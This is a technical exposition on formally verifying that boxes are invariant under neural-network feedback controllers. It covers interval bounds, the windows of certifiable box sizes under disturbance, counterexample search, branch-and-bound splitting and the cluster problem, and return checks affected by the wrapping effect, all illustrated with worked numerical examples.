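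Bourgois and Jaulin (2021), in *Interval centred form for proving stability of non-linear discrete-time systems*, give the closest published version of the scaling argument. They study discrete-time systems with next state f(x) and use the centred bound to check whether a cube around the equilibrium returns to its own interior. If the system is exponentially stable, the true image of a small cube after some number of steps k fits inside a smaller copy of the cube. The remaining margin is proportional to the cube's size, while the error of the centred bound shrinks faster than the cube. They conclude that for every sufficiently small cube, the check succeeds after some number of steps.

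Bourgois and Jaulin's check is less strict than a face test because it can take several steps to succeed. In one of their examples, the system rotates a three-dimensional state and shrinks it by a factor of 0.8. The rotation can carry the corners of a cube outside it, even though every state gets closer to the origin. The algorithm needs three steps to succeed from a cube of half-width 0.004. If it does not succeed within a set number of steps, it returns "false", but they stress that this leaves stability undetermined.

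### The window of certifiable sizes

Without a disturbance, one can make the box as small as necessary. A disturbance rules this out, because it pushes just as hard on a small box as on a large one. Suppose it adds up to w to the outward speed. The margin is then about μs − w, and the face passes if

Ks² − μs + w ≤ 0.

This holds for s between

(μ − √(μ² − 4Kw))/(2K) and (μ + √(μ² − 4Kw))/(2K).

With μ = 1, K = 2 and w = 0.08, the square root is 0.6 and the window runs from 0.1 to 0.4. The slack is largest in the middle of the window, at s = μ/(2K) = 0.25. If w exceeds μ²/(4K), which is 0.125 here, no size passes.

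A small closed loop reproduces these numbers exactly. Let

x₁' = −x₁ − x₂² + d, x₂' = N(x₂),

where the disturbance d lies between −0.08 and 0.08, and the network computes N(x₂) = −x₂. On a square of half-width s, the centred bound for −x₂² is [−2s², 2s²]. The computed outward speed is therefore 2s² − s + 0.08 on both faces for x₁. At s = 0.05 it is 0.035, at s = 0.25 it is −0.045, and at s = 0.5 it is 0.08. Only the middle square passes.

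The true range of invariant squares is wider. On the face x₁ = −s, the term −x₂² pushes outward at a speed of up to s², so the margin there is s − s² − 0.08. This margin is the smaller of the two, and it is non-negative for s between about 0.088 and 0.912. Most failures at the small end of the window are genuine because the disturbance can push the state out, while failures between 0.4 and 0.912 come only from the bound. The same positive number can therefore mean that the box should be larger in one case and smaller in the other.

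With a disturbance limit of 0.15, the centred bound certifies no square of any size, although squares with half-widths from 0.184 to 0.816 are still invariant.

The cubic example also has such a window, although its error is not second-order. The table gives the range of square sizes that pass with a disturbance of up to 0.04 added to x₁', and the largest disturbance for which some square still passes.

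| Bound on the cubic example | Half-widths that pass with disturbance 0.04 | Largest disturbance for which a square passes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.147 to 1.491 | 1.06, at s = 1.155 |
| Jacobian-based | 0.160 to 0.857 | 0.204, at s = 0.816 |
| Natural | 0.186 to 0.381 | 0.048, at s = 0.289 |

The lower limits are close together because all three bounds are fairly tight on small squares, but the upper limits are far apart. The closed loop can withstand a disturbance about 22 times as large as the largest one the natural bound can certify, but only on a square four times as wide as the one used for that certificate.

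Bourgois and Jaulin make a similar compromise when choosing the size of a box. In their localisation example, a robot uses Newton's method to work out its position from its distances to two landmarks. They want to prove that the method converges for every true position in a small square. They advise making the box of initial errors small, but large compared with that square. For squares of width 0.001, they give the error box a half-width of √0.001, or about 0.032. The square root makes sense in terms of the window. If an uncertainty of size δ reduces the margin in proportion to δ, the lower end of the window also shrinks in proportion to δ, while the upper end stays near μ/K, so √δ lies between them for small enough δ.

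A first-order error narrows the window from both sides, because it uses up part of the margin at every size. The condition becomes

Ks² − (μ − L)s + w ≤ 0,

so L acts like a reduction in μ. In the example with μ = 1, K = 2 and w = 0.08, a value of L = 0.2 is enough to reduce the window to the single size s = 0.2. An error equal to only a fifth of the undisturbed margin thus removes nearly all the certifiable sizes.

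### When the estimate breaks down

The estimate keeps only the linear part of the margin and the leading part of the error. On larger boxes, the neglected terms can change the answer in either direction.

In the cubic example, the estimate is too pessimistic. For s up to about 0.577, the natural bound's error is 2s³ and the true margin is 0.25s + s³. If we used only the linear part of the margin, we would expect the test to fail when 2s³ exceeds 0.25s, at s = 0.354. The actual limit is 0.5 because the cubic term slows the outward motion, which increases the margin. For the Jacobian-based bound, the error is s³ for small s, and the same reasoning gives a limit of 0.5, but the actual limit is 0.866.

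The estimate can also be too optimistic. On the face x₁ = −s of the quadratic example, the centred bound's error is s². Without a disturbance, the estimate with μ = 1 and K = 1 predicts that squares up to s = 1 pass. But the margin on this face is s − s², so the test fails beyond s = 0.5. A cautious estimate includes the second-order loss of margin in K, which gives K = 2 and the correct limit.

Three further assumptions are easy to overlook.

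- **The box is centred on the equilibrium.** A trained network rarely places the equilibrium exactly at the target. In the leader and follower system, Harapanahalli and colleagues first simulate the undisturbed vehicles until they come to rest, about 0.01 from the origin in one direction, and build their candidate set around that state. If the pull towards the equilibrium has strength 1, a box centred 0.01 away loses 0.01 of the margin on one face. The disturbance in that system costs at most 0.005.
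- **The disturbance adds directly to the rate of change.** If it multiplies the state instead, as an uncertain friction coefficient would, its effect shrinks with the box. It then reduces μ and adds nothing to w.
- **The closed loop has a linear approximation at the equilibrium.** If a ReLU switches on or off exactly there, the motion can follow different linear formulas on the two sides, however small the box is. The margin may still be proportional to s, but μ has to be the worst value over all the pieces.

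The estimate is therefore a guide to which sizes to try, and the face test still has to certify the box itself.

### What makes K large

Curvature in the plant is the most direct cause. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Bivariate range functions with superior convergence order*, give a formula that shows how it enters. For a function g of two variables on a square of half-width r, one of their bounds takes the exact range of the linear approximation at the centre and extends it at each end by

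(r²/2)(|g₁₁| + 2|g₁₂| + |g₂₂|),

where the gⱼₖ are the second derivatives, bounded over the square. The true range may fall short of the linear range by the same amount. The error at either end is therefore at most r² times the sum in brackets, and K is at most that sum.

The centred bound behaves similarly but with a larger constant, because it multiplies the steepest slope by the full distance. For −x₂² in the quadratic example, the centred bound gives [−2s², 2s²], while the bound with second derivatives gives [−s², s²]. With a disturbance of 0.08, the second-derivative test is s² − s + 0.08 ≤ 0, which widens the window from 0.1 ≤ s ≤ 0.4 to about 0.088 ≤ s ≤ 0.912, the whole range of invariant squares.

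Zhang and colleagues also construct bounds whose errors shrink like the third or fourth power of the width, and they find that the third-order bounds best balance tightness and computing time. If the error is Ks³, the estimated size limit is √(μ/K) instead of μ/K. Higher-order bounds help most on small boxes, where the face may already pass with a simpler bound.

Curvature can also limit the invariant set itself. Multiplying the cubic term of the first example by 4 halves all three limits, to 0.25 for the natural bound, 0.433 for the Jacobian-based bound and 0.75 for true invariance, so each bound still certifies the same proportion of invariant squares.

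**Coupling between coordinates.** The mixed derivative g₁₂ counts twice in the formula, so products of different coordinates can add a lot to K. Take x₁' = −x₁ + kx₂x₃ on a cube of half-width s. The true maximum of the product term is ks², but the centred bound adds the effects of the two coordinates and gives 2ks², an error of ks². Products like this occur in the equations of a rotating rigid body. With n states, each face has n − 1 free coordinates and up to (n − 1)² terms in the corresponding sum, which is 49 terms for eight states. Linear coupling reduces μ through the terms |Mᵢⱼ|ξⱼ, and it can also create a first-order error if the program bounds the plant and the controller separately.

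Mao and colleagues point out that if no ReLU has an input of exactly zero at the centre of a box, a small enough box contains no kinks, and the network is linear on it. As the box grows, it reaches the kinks one after another, and the affine bounds start to loosen. A single value of K cannot describe the resulting error, which is zero up to some box size and then rises abruptly.

Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, prove a related result about interval propagation through whole networks. They found that in trained image classifiers, more ReLUs are off than on, so the centres of the input intervals tend to be negative. Under this condition, the average radius of a ReLU's output interval grows faster than in proportion to the radius of its input interval. For example, if the centres follow a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 0.5, only about 2%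 of the ReLUs are on at the centre of the box. The average output radius is then about 2% of the input radius for very small intervals and approaches 50% for very large ones. Linear layers multiply the radius by the same factor at every size, mostly between 10 and 100 in the networks they measured. Shrinking the box therefore reduces the looseness from ReLUs more than proportionally, but reduces the looseness from linear layers only in proportion to the box's size.

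A kink at the equilibrium never leaves the box. The network in the cubic example has both of its kinks there, and the limit of 0.866 relied on knowing that N(x₂) = x₂. A verifier that bounds the two ReLUs separately gets the upper affine bound

N(x₂) ≤ s/2 + (1/2 + α)x₂,

where α is the slope of the lower line for the second ReLU. With α = 1/2, the slope is correct but the bound is too high by s/2 everywhere. The computed outward speed on small squares is then s + s/2 − 1.25s = 0.25s, so the face fails at every size. With α = 0 it passes up to s = 0.645. The best choice is α = 1/4, which reaches 0.707, though the computed speed is exactly zero and leaves no room for rounding errors. For the cancelling network, by contrast, the best slope was 1/2.

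To save time, a program can bound the derivatives once, over a region that contains many candidate boxes, and reuse the bounds for every face. The formula of Harapanahalli and colleagues allows this. But the width of these bounds then no longer shrinks with the box, so the error becomes first-order in the box's width instead of second-order.

The cubic example shows how large this effect can be. If the program bounds the slope 1 − 3x₂² for all x₂ between −1 and 1, it gets [−2, 1]. On any smaller square, it multiplies this interval by [−s, s] and gets an upper limit of 2s. The computed outward speed is then 2s − 1.25s = 0.75s, so every square fails, even those that pass with plain interval arithmetic. If the region extends only to 0.866, the slope lies in [−1.25, 1], the computed speed is zero, and every square inside the region passes.

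Reusing an affine bound on the network can also add a constant error, which acts like an extra disturbance and raises the lower end of the window. Harapanahalli and colleagues avoid both problems in their eight-state system by recomputing the region for each of the shrinking sets.

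## Finding out why a check failed

A failed face test means only that the computed outward speed, e − m, is positive on at least one face. Further work on the failing faces can lead to one of three verdicts.

- **Certified:** the program has proved that no state on any face moves outward, so the box is invariant.
- **Refuted:** the program has found a state on a face that moves outward under an allowed disturbance, so the box is not invariant.
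- **Undecided:** the program has used up its time or memory without establishing either.

The procedure has three steps.

1. Compute the outward speed on all 2n faces and set aside the faces that pass.
2. Search each remaining face for a state that moves outward. A single one refutes invariance.
3. If the search finds none, tighten the bound until every face passes or the budget runs out.

Li and colleagues describe a similar sequence for α,β-CROWN, which searches for a counterexample, computes one bound over the whole region, and then divides the region into smaller and smaller parts.

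### What the size of the violation reveals

If the box is invariant, the margin m is at least zero, so the bounding error must be at least as large as the violation. For example, in the cubic system from the discussion of box size, the natural bound gives an outward speed of 0.75 on the face x₁ = 1 of the square with half-width s = 1. A better bound would have to reduce the error by at least 0.75 for this face to pass.

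It also helps to find the states where each term reaches its maximum. In the cubic system, the two terms reach their maxima at opposite ends of the face, so the bound is loose. If all the terms reach their maxima at the same state, the bound is exact, and a failed check means that state is a counterexample. This happens with x₁' = x₂, where the only term is largest at a corner of the box.

### Searching for a state that moves outward

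A common search method is projected gradient ascent. The program picks many random states on the face and moves each one in the direction that increases the outward speed fastest. If a coordinate passes one of its limits, the program resets it to that limit. It can vary the disturbance in the same way.

A search from a single starting state can miss a state that leaves the box. On the square with s = 1.6, the cubic system has x₁' = −2 + x₂ − x₂³ on the face x₁ = 1.6. A search that maximizes x₁' from a start above x₂ = −0.577 stops at a local maximum at x₂ = 0.577, where the state moves inward at speed 1.615. A search that starts below −0.577 ends at the corner x₂ = −1.6, where x₁' = 0.496 and the state leaves the box. Only about a third of random starts lead to this corner, so ten random starts all miss it about 2% of the time. Checking the corners directly always finds it, and even with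 eight state variables each face has only 128 corners.

Rounding can turn a true rate of zero into a tiny positive number. The program should therefore use interval arithmetic to re-evaluate the rate at the state it found, and accept the counterexample only if the lower bound is above zero.

A search that finds no violation does not prove that none exists, a limitation that Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) point out for sampling methods in general in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*. Still, the highest outward speed it finds is a lower bound on the true worst speed. For the cubic system at s = 1, this lower bound is −0.865 and the natural upper bound is 0.75. The face remains undecided because zero lies between them.

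### Exact bounds for linear plants

For a linear plant with a ReLU network, an optimiser can compute the worst outward speed exactly. On an upper face Uᵢ, Harapanahalli and colleagues maximise

(Ax + BN(x) + Dw)ᵢ

over all states x on the face and all allowed disturbances w. Only the ReLUs inside N are nonlinear, and *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020) shows how to describe each of them with linear inequalities and a switch. Suppose the ReLU's input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, and call its output y. Introduce a variable t that must be 0 or 1, and require

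y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ z − l(1 − t), y ≤ ut.

If t = 1, the second and third inequalities imply y = z. If t = 0, the first and fourth imply y = 0. The whole problem is now a mixed-integer linear program.

A solver usually begins by letting t take any value between 0 and 1. The last two inequalities then bound y from above by the chord between the ReLU's values at l and u, the same upper line that CROWN uses. If the resulting bound is too loose, the solver picks one of the switches and solves the problem with it set to 0 and again with it set to 1.

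The cancelling network N(x) = relu(−2x₂) − relu(2x₂) needs only one such step. On the face x₁ = 1, plain interval arithmetic gave a bound of 3, and the relaxed problem gives a maximum of 0. Fixing the first ReLU as on or off gives −1 in both cases, which is the true rate.

A solver that runs to completion decides every face. If the maximum is positive, the state that attains it is a counterexample. If the solver stops early, it still returns an upper bound on the maximum and the best state found so far.

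The amount of computation depends on how many ReLUs can change sign on the face, since each of them needs its own switch. The leader vehicle's network has 200 hidden ReLUs, so there could be up to 2²⁰⁰ (about 10⁶⁰) combinations. Solvers rule out most combinations without examining them, and do so faster when the limits l and u are tight. According to *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2022), these limits can come from interval arithmetic, zonotopes or linear programming. Even so, the number of combinations solvers must examine can grow exponentially with the number of switches, and Harapanahalli and colleagues describe such programs as tractable only for small networks.

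The plant must also be linear, which rules out the cubic system and the leader vehicle, whose model contains a tanh term. *OVERT* (2021) extends mixed-integer programming to nonlinear plants by enclosing their equations between piecewise-linear bounds. The optimiser solves the resulting problem exactly, but the result still includes the error from the enclosure.

### Splitting a face

Splitting works for any plant with a usable inclusion function. The program divides the face into smaller boxes and bounds the outward speed on each. If every piece passes, the face passes. Shrinking the whole box reduces both the error and the margin, but splitting leaves the face where it is and reduces only the error.

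In the cubic system at s = 1, a single cut at x₂ = 0 is enough. On the piece with x₂ between 0 and 1, the network's output is at most 1 and −x₂³ is at most 0. On the piece with x₂ between −1 and 0, these two limits are swapped. Either way, the computed outward speed is

−1.25 + 1 + 0 = −0.25,

and the face passes. By symmetry so does the face x₁ = −1, and the other two faces passed from the start. The square is therefore certified. The cut works because no piece contains both of the states that the original bound had combined. The same cut certifies every square up to s = 1.118, whereas natural bounds without splitting stopped at 0.5.

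Larger squares need more pieces. The table shows how many pieces the face x₁ = s needs with natural bounds, both when all pieces have the same width and when the program halves only the pieces that fail.

| Half-width s | Margin | Equal pieces | Halving only failed pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.865 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.25 | 0.859 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.4 | 0.406 | 7 | 4 |
| 1.49 | 0.045 | 67 | 8 |
| 1.5 | 0 | no number is enough | no number is enough |

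The linear system's box with half-widths 2 and 1 failed under the interconnection-based bound, which gave an outward speed of 3 on the face x₂ = 1. On a piece of this face where x₁ lies between p and p + h, the plant's term x₁ is at most p + h and the command is at most −3p − 3. The computed speed is

(p + h) − 2 − 3p − 3 = h − 2p − 5.

This is largest on the leftmost piece, where p = −2 and the speed is h − 1. The face is 4 units long, so cutting it into four gives h = 1, and the computed speeds on the four pieces are 0, −2, −4 and −6. All four pass, though the first has zero slack. Cutting the face into eight would give the leftmost piece a slack of 0.5. The lower face also passes, by symmetry.

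Four pieces are enough at every size of this box, because its error and margin shrink together.

On a face with several free coordinates, the program must also choose which one to cut. The simplest rule is to halve the longest side. Li and colleagues often prefer to multiply each side's length by the slope of the affine bound along it and halve the side with the largest product. In one illustration, Jafarpour and colleagues instead divide a square into a uniform grid of 1,024 parts to tighten a natural bound.

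Suppose the bounding error on a piece goes to zero as the piece shrinks. If every face has a positive margin, splitting will eventually certify the box. If some state on a face moves outward, so do its neighbours on that face, and the whole computed interval will be positive on a small enough piece around it, which refutes invariance. If the disturbance enters nonlinearly, the program may have to split its range too. Only a box whose smallest margin is exactly zero can stay undecided however long the program runs.

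### When the margin is zero

Zero margins arise in searches for the largest invariant box of a given shape, because if every margin were positive, a slightly larger box would also be invariant.

The cubic system reaches this limit at s = 1.5. At the corner x₁ = 1.5, x₂ = −1.5, the rate is

x₁' = −1.875 − 1.5 + 3.375 = 0.

On the end piece of the face, x₂ lies between −1.5 and −1.5 + h. The network's output is at most −1.5 + h and the cubic term is at most 3.375, so the natural bound gives an outward speed of exactly h. Halving the end piece twenty times reduces the computed speed to about 0.000003, but the piece still fails. The square is invariant, but no finite number of cuts will prove it with this bound.

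A cornered Jacobian-based bound succeeds with two cuts, at x₂ = 0 and x₂ = −0.75. On the piece from −1.5 to −0.75, neither ReLU's input changes sign, so a verifier obtains N(x₂) = x₂ exactly. The slope of x₂ − x₂³ is 1 − 3x₂², which lies between −5.75 and −0.6875 on this piece, so the function decreases and expanding around the corner x₂ = −1.5 gives its true maximum, 1.875. The computed outward speed is −1.875 + 1.875 = 0, and the piece passes. Natural bounds are enough for the other two pieces.

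This proof holds in exact arithmetic. The numbers in this example are short binary fractions, which a computer stores exactly. With numbers that must be rounded, rounding upward would usually leave a tiny positive speed, and the piece would fail. In practice, it may be better to certify the square with s = 1.49, which needs only eight pieces and natural bounds.

The trick also depends on where the worst state lies. If it were in the interior of the face, the slope would change sign there, and the cornered bound would have some error on every piece around it.

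### The cluster problem

Researchers in global optimisation met the same difficulty in the 1990s. *Branch and bound* finds the minimum of a function by splitting its domain, bounding the function on each piece, and discarding pieces that cannot contain the minimum. *Certified Global Minima for a Benchmark of Difficult Optimization Problems* (2020) gives the example x⁴ − 4x² on [−1, 4]. The function equals −3 at x = 1, and its natural lower bound on [3, 4] is 17, so the program can discard that piece. Near the true minimum of −4, at x = √2, the values differ so little that even a small bounding error prevents the program from discarding a piece. Many tiny pieces accumulate there, which is known as the cluster problem.

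The face test checks whether the maximum outward speed is at most zero, and small pieces accumulate around the worst state in the same way. To estimate roughly how their number depends on the bound, suppose the worst state lies in the interior of the face and the inward speed at distance d from it is about m + cd². The inward speed is then at most about 2m within a distance of √(m/c).

- With a first-order error Lh on a piece of width h, pieces in this region can be at most about 2m/L wide. The region needs about L/√(cm) pieces along each axis. In eight dimensions, a face has seven free coordinates, so dividing the margin by 4 multiplies the number of pieces by 2⁷ = 128.
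- With a second-order error Kh², the pieces can be about √(2m/K) wide. The region then needs about √(2K/c) pieces along each axis, however small the margin is.

Published results agree with this estimate. According to *Quasi Branch and Bound for Smooth Global Optimization* (2020), the computation needed to find a minimum to within a tolerance ε is generally polynomial in 1/ε for first-order bounds and proportional to log(1/ε) for second-order bounds. Kannan and Barton report Neumaier's finding that second-order bounds can still require exponentially many boxes in the worst case, which corresponds in the estimate to raising √(2K/c) to the power of the number of free coordinates. In *The cluster problem revisited*, Wechsung, Schaber and Barton (2013) found that the problem disappears if the constant in a second-order bound is below a certain threshold. Similarly, in the estimate, a single piece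 covers the region once K is at most c/2.

First-order bounds can be enough if the worst state is at a corner, because the inward speed then usually grows in proportion to the distance from that corner. In the cubic system near s = 1.5, halving the margin adds only about one cut.

### The cost in eight dimensions

A box in eight dimensions has 16 faces, each with seven free coordinates. Halving every axis of every face gives 16 × 2⁷ = 2,048 pieces. Ten cells per axis give 16 × 10⁷, or 160 million, and a hundred per axis give 1.6 × 10¹⁵. At a million pieces per second, checking the 160 million would take under three minutes, but checking the finest grid would take about 50 years.

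Halving only the failed pieces can avoid most of this work, as it did for the cubic system at s = 1.49. The saving is smaller if the margin is thin over much of the face. It is also worth trying a tighter bound before splitting, since in the linear example the interaction-based bound certifies the box without any splits.

### Branch and bound for neural certificates

Recent work applies the same method to Lyapunov functions and barrier functions. A *barrier function* B defines a candidate set as the states where B is at least zero. In a common version of the proof, the rate of change of B plus B must never be negative inside the set. At the edge, where B = 0, B therefore cannot decrease, which is Nagumo's condition for a set that need not be a box. A *control* barrier function only requires that some allowed command meet the condition.

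*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that verifies barrier functions that are themselves neural networks. For each region, the program computes linear lower and upper bounds on the barrier condition. The lower bound can prove that the condition holds, and the upper bound can prove that it fails somewhere. If neither succeeds, the program splits the region along its longest edge. The regions are simplices (triangles in two dimensions) because boxes are less suited to a condition that couples several coordinates.

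They verified all six of their test cases over the whole domain, using an old graphics card with 6 GB of memory. The systems have two to four states, and a typical domain runs from −2 to 2 in both coordinates. For barrier networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, verification took between 1.7 seconds, with 1,432 regions, and 36 minutes, with 3.0 million regions. A larger network, with hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 units, took 145 seconds. dReal, a general solver for formulas with nonlinear real functions, took 635 seconds on the case their program verified in 1.7 seconds, and timed out on two others. Their program made most of its cuts where the condition or the barrier function was close to zero, which is consistent with the cluster problem.

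Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, train a controller and a Lyapunov function together for discrete-time systems. During training they split the state space wherever the bounds are too loose, then pass the pieces to α,β-CROWN for the final proof. The table gives the volume of the region from which every trajectory provably converges, and the share of the search box that this region fills.

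| System | States | Certified volume | Share of the box | Pieces visited in the final proof | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum, large torque | 2 | 505.4 | 88% | 12 | 1.8 seconds |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 1.35 | 8% | 17,940 | 2.7 seconds |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 54.39 | 1% | 154 million | 49 seconds |
| Planar quadrotor with estimated state | 8 | 0.0000011 | 0.1% | 2.7 billion | 0.8 hours |

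The volumes are in different units, so only the shares can be compared between systems. For the eight-state quadrotor, the previous best method took 8.9 hours to verify a region 164 times smaller. Shi and colleagues still list the restriction to low-dimensional systems as a limitation.

Higher-order bounds can also reduce the number of pieces. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) derives first- and second-order bounds from Taylor expansions for this purpose. The first-order bounds use a limit on the size of the second derivative. Each piece takes slightly longer to bound, but the program can discard many more early.

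For Lyapunov functions in continuous time, Li and colleagues also include a partial face test. The certified region may touch the surrounding box, and trajectories could escape there, so the verifier checks that the motion does not point outward on the parts of the box's boundary that belong to the region.

### What an evaluator should report

A verdict is useful only if others can tell what it applies to and how the evaluator reached it. The report should contain:

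- the plant's equations, the network's weights, the disturbance limits and the exact box;
- the verdict for the box, and the computed outward speed on each face;
- for a refuted box, the state, the disturbance and the confirmed outward rate, which anyone can check with a single evaluation;
- for an undecided box, the highest rate found by the search, the best upper bound, and the location of the pieces that still fail;
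- the bounding method, the number of pieces, the time limit and whether the software controls rounding errors.

For the cubic system at s = 1, an evaluator who stopped before splitting would report that the worst outward speed on the face x₁ = 1 lies between −0.865 and 0.75. The negative lower bound means the search found no outward motion, and the upper bound must still fall by at least 0.75 to certify the face.

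A face that is 99.9% certified is still undecided, because a trajectory can leave through a single remaining piece. The share of pieces that passed is therefore not a probability of safety. The remaining pieces are not likely counterexamples, either. In the eight-state quadrotor study, 6% of the pieces were still unverified at the end of training, and all of them passed after further splitting.

Recording an undecided result as unsafe is a mistake, because the result may reflect only the method and the time limit. Shi and colleagues ran the verifier on the eight-state controller twice. It had not finished after 12 hours when it started from the undivided box, but it proved the same property in 0.8 hours when it started from the pieces saved during training.

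A counterexample to a box's invariance shows that a trajectory leaves the box, but it doesn't prove that the controller is unsafe. The trajectory may never reach an unsafe state, and a box with other proportions or a set of another shape may still be invariant. To conclude that the controller is unsafe, the evaluator needs a trajectory that starts in an allowed state and reaches an unsafe one.

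## Proving invariance by following a box over time

A box can still lead to a safety proof if it fails the face test because some states actually leave it. If all trajectories that start in the box are back inside it at the same later time T, the states they visit up to time T form an invariant set. A program can check for this by using the embedding system to move the limits of the box over time and testing whether the moving box fits inside the original at time T.

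### Why one return is enough

Let X be the starting set, and let S contain every state the closed loop can reach from X between times 0 and T. Suppose every state reachable at time T lies in X.

The set S is invariant. For each state in S, some trajectory from X reaches it at a time t ≤ T. Under any allowed disturbance, that trajectory then stays in S until time T, by the definition of S, and is in X at time T. From then on it is a trajectory starting in X, so it stays in S for another T units of time and ends up in X again. Repeating this step covers all later times.

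The proof assumes that the closed-loop equation does not change with time and that one allowed disturbance followed by another is also allowed. It works without the exact reachable sets, because the condition holds if a computed box contains the reachable set at time T and lies in X. If the boxes up to time T also contain no unsafe state, every trajectory from X is safe forever.

The return check can also handle a digital controller that updates its command at fixed intervals and holds it in between. The face test does not apply directly to such a system, because the command depends on an earlier state. The return check works for trajectories that start at an update if T is a whole number of intervals. Bourgois and Jaulin's stability check, which tests whether a small cube returns to its own interior within several steps, uses a similar idea in discrete time.

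### The wrapping effect

Consider the system

x₁' = x₂, x₂' = −x₁.

Every trajectory circles the origin once every 2π units of time. The square with half-width 1 rotates without changing size and covers its original region exactly after a quarter turn. The exact reachable set therefore passes the return check at T = π/2, and S is the disc of radius √2 that the rotating square sweeps out.

Now follow the square with the embedding system. On the face x₁ = r₁, the largest value of x₁' is r₂, and on the face x₂ = r₂, the largest value of x₂' is r₁. The half-widths obey

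r₁' = r₂, r₂' = r₁,

so both grow like e^t. The box is 4.8 times as wide after a quarter turn and 535 times as wide after a full turn. The smallest box around the true square never has a half-width above √2.

The inclusion function is minimal here, since each variable occurs once. Jafarpour and colleagues prove that no other inclusion function gives an embedding system with smaller boxes at any time. The wrapping effect still occurs, because a box cannot represent a tilted square. As soon as the square turns, the box around it contains extra states near the box's corners, and the embedding system moves the limits fast enough to contain those states too.

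Shorter steps make it worse. Suppose a program rotates the box exactly through an angle h (up to 90°), encloses the result in a new box, and repeats. Each step multiplies the half-width by cos h + sin h.

| New boxes per turn | Angle per step | Growth in one turn |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 1 |
| 8 | 45° | 16 |
| 12 | 30° | 42 |
| 36 | 10° | 199 |
| 360 | 1° | 480 |
| continuous | | 535 |

### Wrapping and loose face bounds

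Adding damping of strength 0.5 gives

x₁' = −0.5x₁ + x₂, x₂' = −x₁ − 0.5x₂.

The square with half-width 1 is not invariant, because x₁' = 0.5 at the corner where both coordinates equal 1. But the true set shrinks like e^(−0.5t) as it rotates, and by about t = 0.69 it lies entirely inside the original square. The half-width of the interval box grows like e^(0.5t). It reaches 1.41 at t = 0.69 and keeps growing, so the box does not fit inside the original square then or later.

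The face test correctly rejected this square with no bounding error, so a tighter bound on the faces or a finer division of them would not change the result.

The cancelling network N(x) = −2x₂ has the opposite problem: the square with half-width 1 is invariant, but it fails the face test if the program bounds the plant and the network separately. With this loose bound, the half-widths obey

r₁' = −r₁ + 4r₂, r₂' = −r₂,

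which gives r₁ = (1 + 4t)e^(−t). The box widens to 1.89 in the first coordinate, then shrinks, and is back inside the square at t = 2.34. The return check thus proves the system safe with the same loose bound that made the face test fail. The price is a larger certified set, which may overlap an obstacle that the true trajectories never touch.

The table adds a third case, in which the damping is 1.5 and the box has half-widths 1 and 2. Some states leave this box, but the interval box still returns.

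| Closed loop and half-widths | Bounding error on the face for x₁ | Invariant? | Exact set inside by | Interval box inside by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, damping 0.5; 1 and 1 | 0 | no | 0.69 | never |
| Rotation, damping 1.5; 1 and 2 | 0 | no | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Cancelling network; 1 and 1 | 4 | yes | always inside | 2.34 |

For a linear closed loop x' = Mx with exact face bounds, the box's half-widths follow the same equation as the state, but with every off-diagonal entry of M replaced by its absolute value. In the damped rotation, this changes the eigenvalues from −a ± i to −a ± 1, where a is the damping. The true system is stable for any positive a, but the interval box shrinks to zero only if a exceeds 1.

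The leader vehicle is a harder case because p' = v, so the position interval widens at a rate equal to the width of the velocity interval. A single box in these coordinates can therefore never fit back inside its starting bounds, however good the controller is.

### How the excess depends on the starting box

Jafarpour and colleagues define a convergence rate for embedding systems as well as for inclusion functions. Let w be the width of the starting box, and suppose there is no disturbance. The rate is the largest exponent q for which

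computed width at time t − true width at time t ≤ M(t) w^q,

where M(t) may depend on time but not on the starting box. The true width is the largest distance between two trajectories from the box, measured along a coordinate axis.

An inclusion function that is monotone and Lipschitz guarantees a rate of at least 1. Jafarpour and colleagues warn that the embedding system can have a rate of only 1 even when the inclusion function is minimal and its own rate is infinite. This happens with the rotation, where a square of half-width s has a computed width of 2se^t at time t and a true width of 2s(|cos t| + |sin t|). The excess is proportional to s, so the computed width grows 535-fold in one turn, whatever the size of the starting square.

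Some systems have no wrapping. If raising one coordinate never lowers the rate of change of another, the trajectories from the lowest and highest corners of the box bound all the others, so the interval box is the tightest possible. The rotation violates this condition because raising x₁ lowers x₂'.

Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, bound the growth over time for any closed loop of this kind. Let E(t) be the largest distance, in any coordinate, between a true trajectory and the limits of the box around it. Then

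E(t) ≤ e^(ct) E(0) + ((e^(ct) − 1)/c)(ℓ_u g + ℓ_w d).

Here g is the largest gap between the network's true output and its computed bounds at a single state, and d is the largest distance between the disturbance and its limits. The constants ℓ_u and ℓ_w bound how strongly the command and the disturbance affect the motion. The largest expansion rate of the embedding system is c, which for a linear system with exact bounds is the largest row sum of M after its off-diagonal entries are replaced by their absolute values.

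The rotation has c = 1, and damping of 0.5 gives c = 0.5, so the formula reproduces the growth found above. If c is negative, the effect of the starting box dies out, but the other two terms settle at a level proportional to 1/|c|. A loose network bound therefore leaves a permanent error even in a strongly damped system.

### Cutting up the starting set

Even with a rate of 1, cutting the starting set into pieces is worthwhile. Each piece grows by the same factor as the whole set would, so a small piece is still small after it grows.

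For the rotation with damping 0.5, the return check passes at t = 1.2 if the square is cut into 16 equal squares. The centre of each box follows a true trajectory, while its half-width grows as 0.25e^(0.5t). By t = 1.2, the centres are within 0.533 of the axes and the half-widths are 0.456, so all 16 boxes fit inside the original square. Nine pieces are not enough at any time. The choice of T also matters. At t = 0.69, when the exact set is only just inside the original square, the check would need nearly 20,000 equal squares.

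For a controller that acts continuously, it is enough to follow the boundary of the starting set, because the motion carries that boundary to the boundary of the set's image. In the damped rotation, the check passes at t = 1.2 with the boundary split into 12 pieces, three per side. *Mixed Monotonicity Reachability Analysis of Neural ODE* uses this property for systems whose whole equation of motion is a neural network.

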